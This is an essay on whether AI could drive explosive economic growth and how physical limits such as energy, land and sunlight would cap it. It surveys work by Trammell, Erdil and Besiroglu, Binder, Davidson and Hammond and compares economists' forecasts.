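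*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows how far GDP can depart from people's well-being. In one example, food is the only product and its supply grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year. People soon have more food than they care about, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. The music makes them better off, yet GDP grows more slowly than it would have without it. If the music later disappeared, GDP would end up lower than if nobody had invented it, although people would have the same amount of food.

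In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagined another version of the United States, identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025, but where the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Because spending shares would have differed along the way, measured growth between the two dates would differ too, and in principle it could be any number. His interviewer, Anson Ho, compared GDP to work in physics, which depends on the path a system takes, whereas internal energy depends only on the system's present state.

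Measured growth could also continue without physical expansion. Trammell describes a model in which every good eventually becomes free and people spend their money on newer ones that are still scarce. Books are a bit like this, since anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, but new novels cost money. In the model, people's satisfaction rises by a fixed amount each year, yet GDP grows by a constant percentage forever. If the new goods were digital, copying them would take very little energy. GDP could then keep growing exponentially on a fixed energy supply, contrary to Murphy's conclusion, but this would not be the "really real" growth Karnofsky had in mind.

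AI is already difficult to measure in GDP. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* says that US computing capacity for AI has been growing by more than 200 percent a year, faster than spending on it. Including better algorithms, it puts growth in quality-adjusted output at more than 2,000 percent a year. But the two rates it gives, a tripling of capacity and a two-thirds fall in the computing needed, would together multiply output by nine, an increase of 800 percent. How much of this growth appears in GDP depends on how statisticians adjust prices for quality.

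Under full automation, GDP could grow slowly even as robots made nearly everything abundant, because people might spend most of their money on things that robots can't multiply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and human company. Trammell notes that banning people from selling their labour or renting out beaches and artefacts would make GDP growth explosive again, but would leave people worse off.

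He recommends tracking energy consumption instead of GDP to measure how fast a civilisation is using up the resources of the universe. If GDP grows by 30 percent a year, energy use could match the Sun's output before year 117, after it, or never.

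## What the timescales imply for forecasts of growth after AGI

Energy use could grow 30 percent a year for 22 years before solar panels covered all the land, and by then it would be more than 300 times what it is now. The planet is therefore large enough for explosive growth to start, although critics sometimes say it is too small. Physical limits would still end that growth sooner than most economic models allow for.

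### Room to grow a hundredfold

Erdil and Besiroglu tested the objection with two ratios. They compared 4.4×10^16 watts of sunlight with 4×10^13 watts of energy use and found that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they estimated that built-up land could expand roughly a hundredfold. They concluded that even if resource use had to rise in step with output, growth could be explosive as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less.

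Both of their energy figures are wrong. The world uses 19 TW, about half what they assumed, and their sunlight figure is a quarter of the 174 PW that Earth intercepts. They seem to have multiplied the average sunlight per square metre of Earth's surface by the area of Earth's disc, which is a quarter of the surface area. The correct ratio is about 9,200, which allows eight more years of growth at 30 percent and makes their case stronger than they thought.

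Land is a tighter limit. The built-up area could grow only 67-fold before it covered all the habitable land, which would take 16 years at 30 percent a year, and solar panels would compete for the same space. Today's economy would need about half a million square kilometres of Binder's panels, bringing the total area it takes up, including buildings, to 2 million square kilometres. The habitable land could hold 50 economies of that size. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would fill it in 15 years, unless people built upwards or put the panels in deserts, as they surely would.

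The 20-year condition is slightly too loose to guarantee growth of 30 percent a year, because a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 percent. At 30 percent, the same rise would take 17 and a half years. But Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if it passes 30 percent in any single year, and they expect it to be fastest near the end of the transition, when machines take over the last tasks that hold everything else back. An average of 26 percent would therefore probably include some explosive years.

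Physical limits cap how much an economy can grow in total, so its average growth rate depends on how many years the expansion takes. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output growing 10,000-fold, about the most Earth's sunlight would allow, over 80 years. That averages only 12 percent a year. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years.

They also used history to estimate the risk of a bottleneck. Since farming began, growth has sped up by a factor of about 30, or one and a half tenfold steps, and has hit one new bottleneck, slow population growth. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold again, though one past bottleneck is very little evidence. They put the real chance well below 40 percent, partly because growth could speed up even if doubling all the machines and digital workers raised output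 by only about 60 percent, and partly because the switch from human to digital workers could itself produce explosive growth for a while.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy about AI and growth, Besiroglu said that a resource can hold back rapid growth only if the economy can't do without it, nothing can replace it, and even an enormous effort couldn't raise its supply tenfold. Energy meets the first two conditions, but for now an enormous effort could still raise its supply tenfold. That increase would support 8.8 years of growth at 30 percent a year. After two such increases, an economy running on solar panels would have little room for a third.

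Another objection is that some of the models predict infinite output, as David Roodman's does by 2047. Davidson replies that every model applies only within certain bounds, and that these ones would stop applying once the economy neared physical limits. In some other models, growth speeds up forever but output stays finite. In Davidson's explosive scenario, which he considers plausible but far from certain, growth speeds up for a while and eventually slows down.

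A simple calculation supports his reply. Suppose output's doubling time halves after every three doublings, a pattern that he and Hadshar thought plausible for robots. An economy that started out growing 30 percent a year would reach infinite output after 16 years, and its energy use would exceed the sunlight reaching Earth after 15. A model could therefore be badly wrong about the last year but still reasonably accurate for most of the earlier ones.

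### An S-shaped path

The logistic curve, on which growth slows as the economy nears its ceiling, is S-shaped. Its equation is:

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y/C)

The economy's growth rate is r(1 − Y/C), where Y is the economy's size, measured here by its energy use, C is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when the ceiling is still far away. While Y is small relative to C, the economy grows almost exponentially. When Y reaches half of C, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

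Rising from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes ln(81)/r years, or about 17 years if growth starts at 30 percent a year. Over that period, annual growth would fall from 27 percent to less than 3 percent. A higher ceiling would delay the start of this slowdown without changing its length.

People living through the first half of the slowdown might not notice it, because the economy would still be adding more each year than the year before. If the ceiling were all the sunlight that reaches Earth, absolute growth would peak at the halfway point, when the annual growth rate had already dropped to 14 percent. Energy use would then be rising each year by about 600 times the world's present total.

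Faster initial growth ends more abruptly. At Binder's central rate of 0.788 per year, growth would stay above 30 percent until the economy reached two thirds of its ceiling, and it would take less than six years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling.

The logistic curve is assumed for convenience, and growth need not follow it. Growth would continue at full speed and then stop if nothing became scarcer until the limit was reached, but it would slow much sooner if the best sites ran out early.

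### If explosive growth began in 2035

As an illustration, the table gives the year in which energy use would reach each ceiling if explosive growth began in 2035 with energy use still at 19 TW. In the accelerating case, the economy's doubling time halves after every three doublings, as above, until it reaches one year, and then stays constant. The last column assumes that energy use keeps growing about two thirds as fast as output.

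| Ceiling | Constant 30 percent | Accelerating to a doubling every year | Output 30 percent, energy 19.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 PW of waste heat (about 2 K of warming) | 2051 | 2047 | 2058 |
| Solar panels on all land | 2057 | 2049 | 2067 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 2070 | 2054 | 2086 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2152 | 2085 | 2207 |

Starting ten years later would make every date ten years later. If energy use kept growing at its recent rate until 2035, the dates in the second column would be about six months earlier.

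Accelerating growth brings forward the date when the economy would use all of the Sun's output by 67 years, but the date when solar panels would cover all land by only eight, because most of the speed-up comes after the first few doublings. If growth weren't capped at one doubling a year, the economy would go from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using all of the Sun's output in under ten months. Cargo from the asteroid belt would take longer than that to reach Mercury's distance from the Sun.

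The logistic curve models growth on Earth more realistically. With a ceiling of 6 PW, the power from solar panels on all land, rapid growth would last about 30 years. The growth rate would start at 30 percent a year in 2035, slip to 27 percent in 2048, fall to half its initial level by 2057 and drop below 3 percent in 2065.

### Reasons growth might slow sooner

Explosive growth could end well before the land ran out if expansion required more and more equipment. Binder calculated a growth rate of 0.48 per year for an economy that runs on present-day solar power and reinvests everything, which is 1.8 times the rate that counts as explosive. The growth rate falls roughly in proportion as each unit of output needs more equipment. If poorer ores and worse sites raised that requirement by about 80 percent, growth would drop below 30 percent a year even if people consumed almost nothing.

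Governments could also decide to stop the growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold it back for decades, because the rewards for evading the rules would be so large. Britain, for example, tried to keep its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament finally gave up on the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

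An agreement to limit land use or waste heat would be much easier to check than one to limit AI training or use, because a government or company can train and use AI in a few buildings but can't hide ten million square kilometres of solar panels. Political limits therefore look more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it.

Growth might also stall after Earth's land is full and before industry in space is large. Suppose the first 3 GW of machinery started work on Mercury only in 2057, when solar panels had covered Earth's land. On Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic assumptions, power capacity on Mercury would take 16 years to match Earth's 6 PW. At 30 percent annual growth, it would take 55 years, and the economy as a whole would barely grow for most of that time. For growth to continue without a pause at that rate, the machinery would have had to start work in 2002. The space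 economy would therefore have to grow much faster than Earth's to avoid a long plateau between two periods of explosive growth.

### Why 2 percent growth can't last either

Karnofsky's comparison with the number of atoms in the galaxy implies that even ordinary growth of 2 percent a year can't last another 8,200 years. People have farmed for longer than that, so the present rate of growth is a brief phase by the standards of human history.

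He describes three ways the present growth could end. In stagnation, the economy approaches its maximum size and people argue over how to divide it. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it hits the limits; an economy that doubled every month could keep doing so for at most 20 years. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI destroys so much that the world never regains its present rate of growth.

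Karnofsky reckons that this century will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, because at most about 82 more centuries could match today's growth rate. He compares the world to a plane speeding down a runway while the passengers discuss how to get comfortable in their seat belts.

The calculation based on the number of atoms in the galaxy proves that growth has to change, but that might not happen for thousands of years. Energy gives a tighter limit, since energy use growing 2 percent a year would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 460 years. Even so, growth could fade gradually over centuries and never explode. The atom calculation therefore adds almost nothing to the case for explosive growth this century, which depends on what AI can do.

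Explosive growth and stagnation can both happen, one after the other. In the 2035 example, the world economy would grow explosively for about 20 years and then nearly stagnate, unless industry had expanded into space by then.

### Who would own the sunlight

A short period of explosive growth could matter for a very long time if those who grew first kept what they had claimed. If two countries start at the same size and both grow by 30 percent a year, but one starts growing five years earlier, it will be 3.7 times as large as the other. If both then expand into unclaimed sunlight until none is left, the first will get 79 percent of it. At 3 percent growth, the same head start would give it 54 percent.

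A larger economy might also grow faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The argument depends on increasing returns. Suppose an economy's growth rate doubles with every eightfold increase in its size, and two economies share neither goods nor technology. If one starts twice as large as the other, it will be 47 times as large by the time it has grown a thousandfold, and its share of their combined output will have risen from 67 to 98 percent.

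This works only if the leader begins with more than half of world output, and no country has that much. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, but the estimate makes sense if its output grows eightfold relative to the rest of the world's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output and could form a trading bloc.

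The most obvious objection is that technology spreads. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought that preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort, such as a small group seizing power or a bloc trying to leave its rivals behind. Another answered that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if China were advancing 100 times faster than normal, its secrets would not reach America 100 times faster.

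Land is a bigger obstacle to dominance, at least on Earth. The United States has about 6 percent of the world's land. If each country could put solar panels only on its own territory, America's share of a fully developed solar economy would be about 6 percent, however early it started, because slower countries would keep growing after it ran out of land. An early lead would last only if the leader used it to gain control of land abroad, the oceans or space. Davidson set aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force.

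The leader could also gain a military advantage. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discussed how twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. They also considered whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race that followed.

Space has no borders to slow a leader's expansion. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own what they mine there. Sunlight is harder to share than ore because collectors close to the Sun shade the ones farther out, so whoever built as close as the equipment could survive the heat could take light from everyone else.

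Within countries, the same compounding would favour people who already own capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital loses value when there are too few workers to use it, and the extra capital raises wages. If robots can replace the workers, this no longer limits inequality. They expect full automation to make inequality rise indefinitely, until the heirs of today's most patient AI investors control all the galaxies.

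Explosive growth would greatly reward people who reinvest their returns instead of spending them. If investments returned 30 percent a year, someone who reinvested everything would be nearly 100 times richer after 35 years than someone who started with the same amount and reinvested half. Returns would then fall as growth slowed, so most of the gap would open within a few decades.

The galaxies are the least convincing part. An owner on Earth could not send instructions to most of them, let alone bring anything back, so it is unclear what owning them would mean. Governments could also interrupt the process at any point through taxes, as long as they still had the power to collect them.

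### What economists and forecasters expect

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. They range from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates, which imply that AI will add about 0.12 percent a year to output over ten years, to a scenario in which growth rises to 18 percent a year.

Acemoglu thinks AI will automate only tasks with a clear measure of success, such as preparing a tax return, and he estimates that these make up about 5 percent of output. He expects workers to move into nursing, teaching and other jobs where AI helps little. Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent growth, thinks tasks differ only in how difficult they are for AI, and he expects it to keep automating harder ones.

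According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Acemoglu's and Korinek's projections differ 25-fold. The true gap in annual rates is about 250-fold, because Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is productivity growth over a decade, while Korinek's figure is for a single year.

In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the sceptics had the stronger case so far, partly because fewer than 10 percent of businesses in most industries used AI and science was not visibly speeding up. But by December a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and AI systems had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. World economic growth has not yet changed noticeably.

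One of the fullest critiques of explosive growth is *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), written by the economist Samuel Hammond and published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond argues that the models predicting such growth depend on returns to research staying the same far outside the range where anyone has measured them. Returns in one industry also don't add up to returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza don't help much with those.

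Hammond expects AI to bring a series of S-curves that add up to a faster but temporary period of growth. The faster the rise, the sooner it will end. Faster growth would also reach physical limits sooner, but he thinks growth would level off far below them, once the available technology had done all it could. He doubts that present institutions could survive even a fraction of the pace, and compares them to a driver who can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600.

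Hammond's argument about demand is weaker. He says that output with no human buyer adds nothing to GDP, and that production would soon outrun consumption if robot owners spent all their income on more robots. But national accounts count investment as output, so robots that built robots would raise GDP for as long as someone was willing to pay for them. He is more persuasive about living standards. A billionaire who sends machines to remake Mars does nothing for anyone else, and most of the growth between Earth's limit and the Sun's could be like that.

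In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade. Besiroglu thought it 65 percent likely once AI could do nearly everything people do, and about 80 percent likely that such AI would arrive this century. Multiplying these gives roughly even odds, the same as in his paper with Erdil. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, with most of that probability on growth near the low end of the explosive range.

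Clancy began with a model in which every invention requires many tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks, progress doubles in speed, but only after the displaced workers retrain for the other half. If each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks and inventions get 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel out. That would explain why growth stayed at about 2 percent through a century of automation. In this model, growth would speed up only if automation became much faster or covered every task.

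Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent that. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Robots may have to learn some jobs as slowly as apprentices do, and people have only so many hours a day for films and games. Besiroglu answered that researchers with a thousand times more brainpower could run many experiments at once, for instance by launching a hundred different rockets instead of improving one design year by year. Clancy replied that this was speculation, and that where AI did cause rapid progress, an industry's products would become so cheap that the industry would hardly count in GDP.

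Physical limits play almost no part in the disagreement between these forecasts. In ten years, an economy would grow to about six times its initial size at 20 percent a year, and about 14 times at 30 percent. Even the restrictive land estimate given above would allow it to reach 50 times its initial size.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public answered questions about the American economy. The typical economist expected it to grow 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s.

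The survey also asked about a rapid scenario, in which by 2030 AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance, but that figure is already dated because AI has advanced a great deal since they answered. Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist predicted growth of only 3.5 percent a year by mid-century and the typical AI expert 5.3 percent, whereas Binder started from a similar premise and got 120 percent.

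The table shows how long energy use would take to match the sunlight reaching Earth if world energy use grew at each rate.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Years to match Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5 percent | 369 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5 percent | 265 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3 percent | 177 |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 18 percent | 55 |
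| Threshold for explosive growth | 30 percent | 35 |
| Binder's central rate | 120 percent | 12 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises several reasons the economists gave for their caution. Electricity, cars and computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Populations are ageing, and no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent.

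Construction times can't explain such low forecasts. When Binder assumed that every new building took two years to come into use, his growth rate fell to 62 percent a year, still far above 3.5 percent. Slow adoption is a better explanation, because the rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Both estimates could be right if people waited decades before letting capable robots run everything.

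Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Their results can't give a probability of explosive growth, because the researchers grouped together all forecasts above 10 percent a year, and some AI experts forecast much faster growth than that. A few of the more optimistic respondents questioned whether American GDP would be the right measure, since statisticians might not count industry in space.

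On the forecasting site Metaculus, 28 people gave a median forecast of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year for humanity's energy use five years after AGI. That is an average of 48 TW, or 2.5 times present use. If energy use were still near today's level when AGI arrived, it would have to grow about 20 percent a year to reach the median, and more than 40 percent a year to reach 967,000 terawatt-hours, the upper end of the forecasters' range.

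Metaculus also has a question titled *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, which will_aldred posted in 2024. The forecast was 1 percent that December, with 37 forecasters, and had dropped to 0.3 percent by November 2025, with 46. Such a small probability is imprecise with so few forecasters, but a low number is reasonable. After five years of 30 percent growth, the economy would be less than four times its present size and would still have plenty of room on Earth.

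### How long the inventions would take

Estimates of when growth would reach the solar ceiling assume that someone has already invented self-replicating factories that work in space. In July 2026, Epoch AI complained that hardly anyone studies how hard such inventions would be. It argued that researchers have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, and then assumed that enough capable AIs could build almost anything. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has suggested that a large population of superhuman AIs might take only a year or two to develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

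Epoch AI found only one public example of the kind of study it proposes, Binder's design for a solar power system that could double within weeks. It pointed out that GDP growth is a poor substitute for such studies, because an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have reached the stars.

Predictions of this kind have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and showed that liquid fuel could get them into space while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successes, and that the failures might look much worse. Both men also showed only that a machine was possible and did not estimate how long it would take to build, as anyone forecasting the date of a Dyson swarm must.

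Epoch AI argues that researchers can make useful forecasts without knowing what a superintelligent AI would think of, which nobody can predict. They could start by estimating what a billion AIs could do if each were as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could develop a space factory in five years, smarter AIs could presumably do it at least as fast. If the expert-level AIs would need 50 years, an economy that began growing explosively in 2035 would fill Earth's land with solar panels almost three decades before it had the machines to expand into space.
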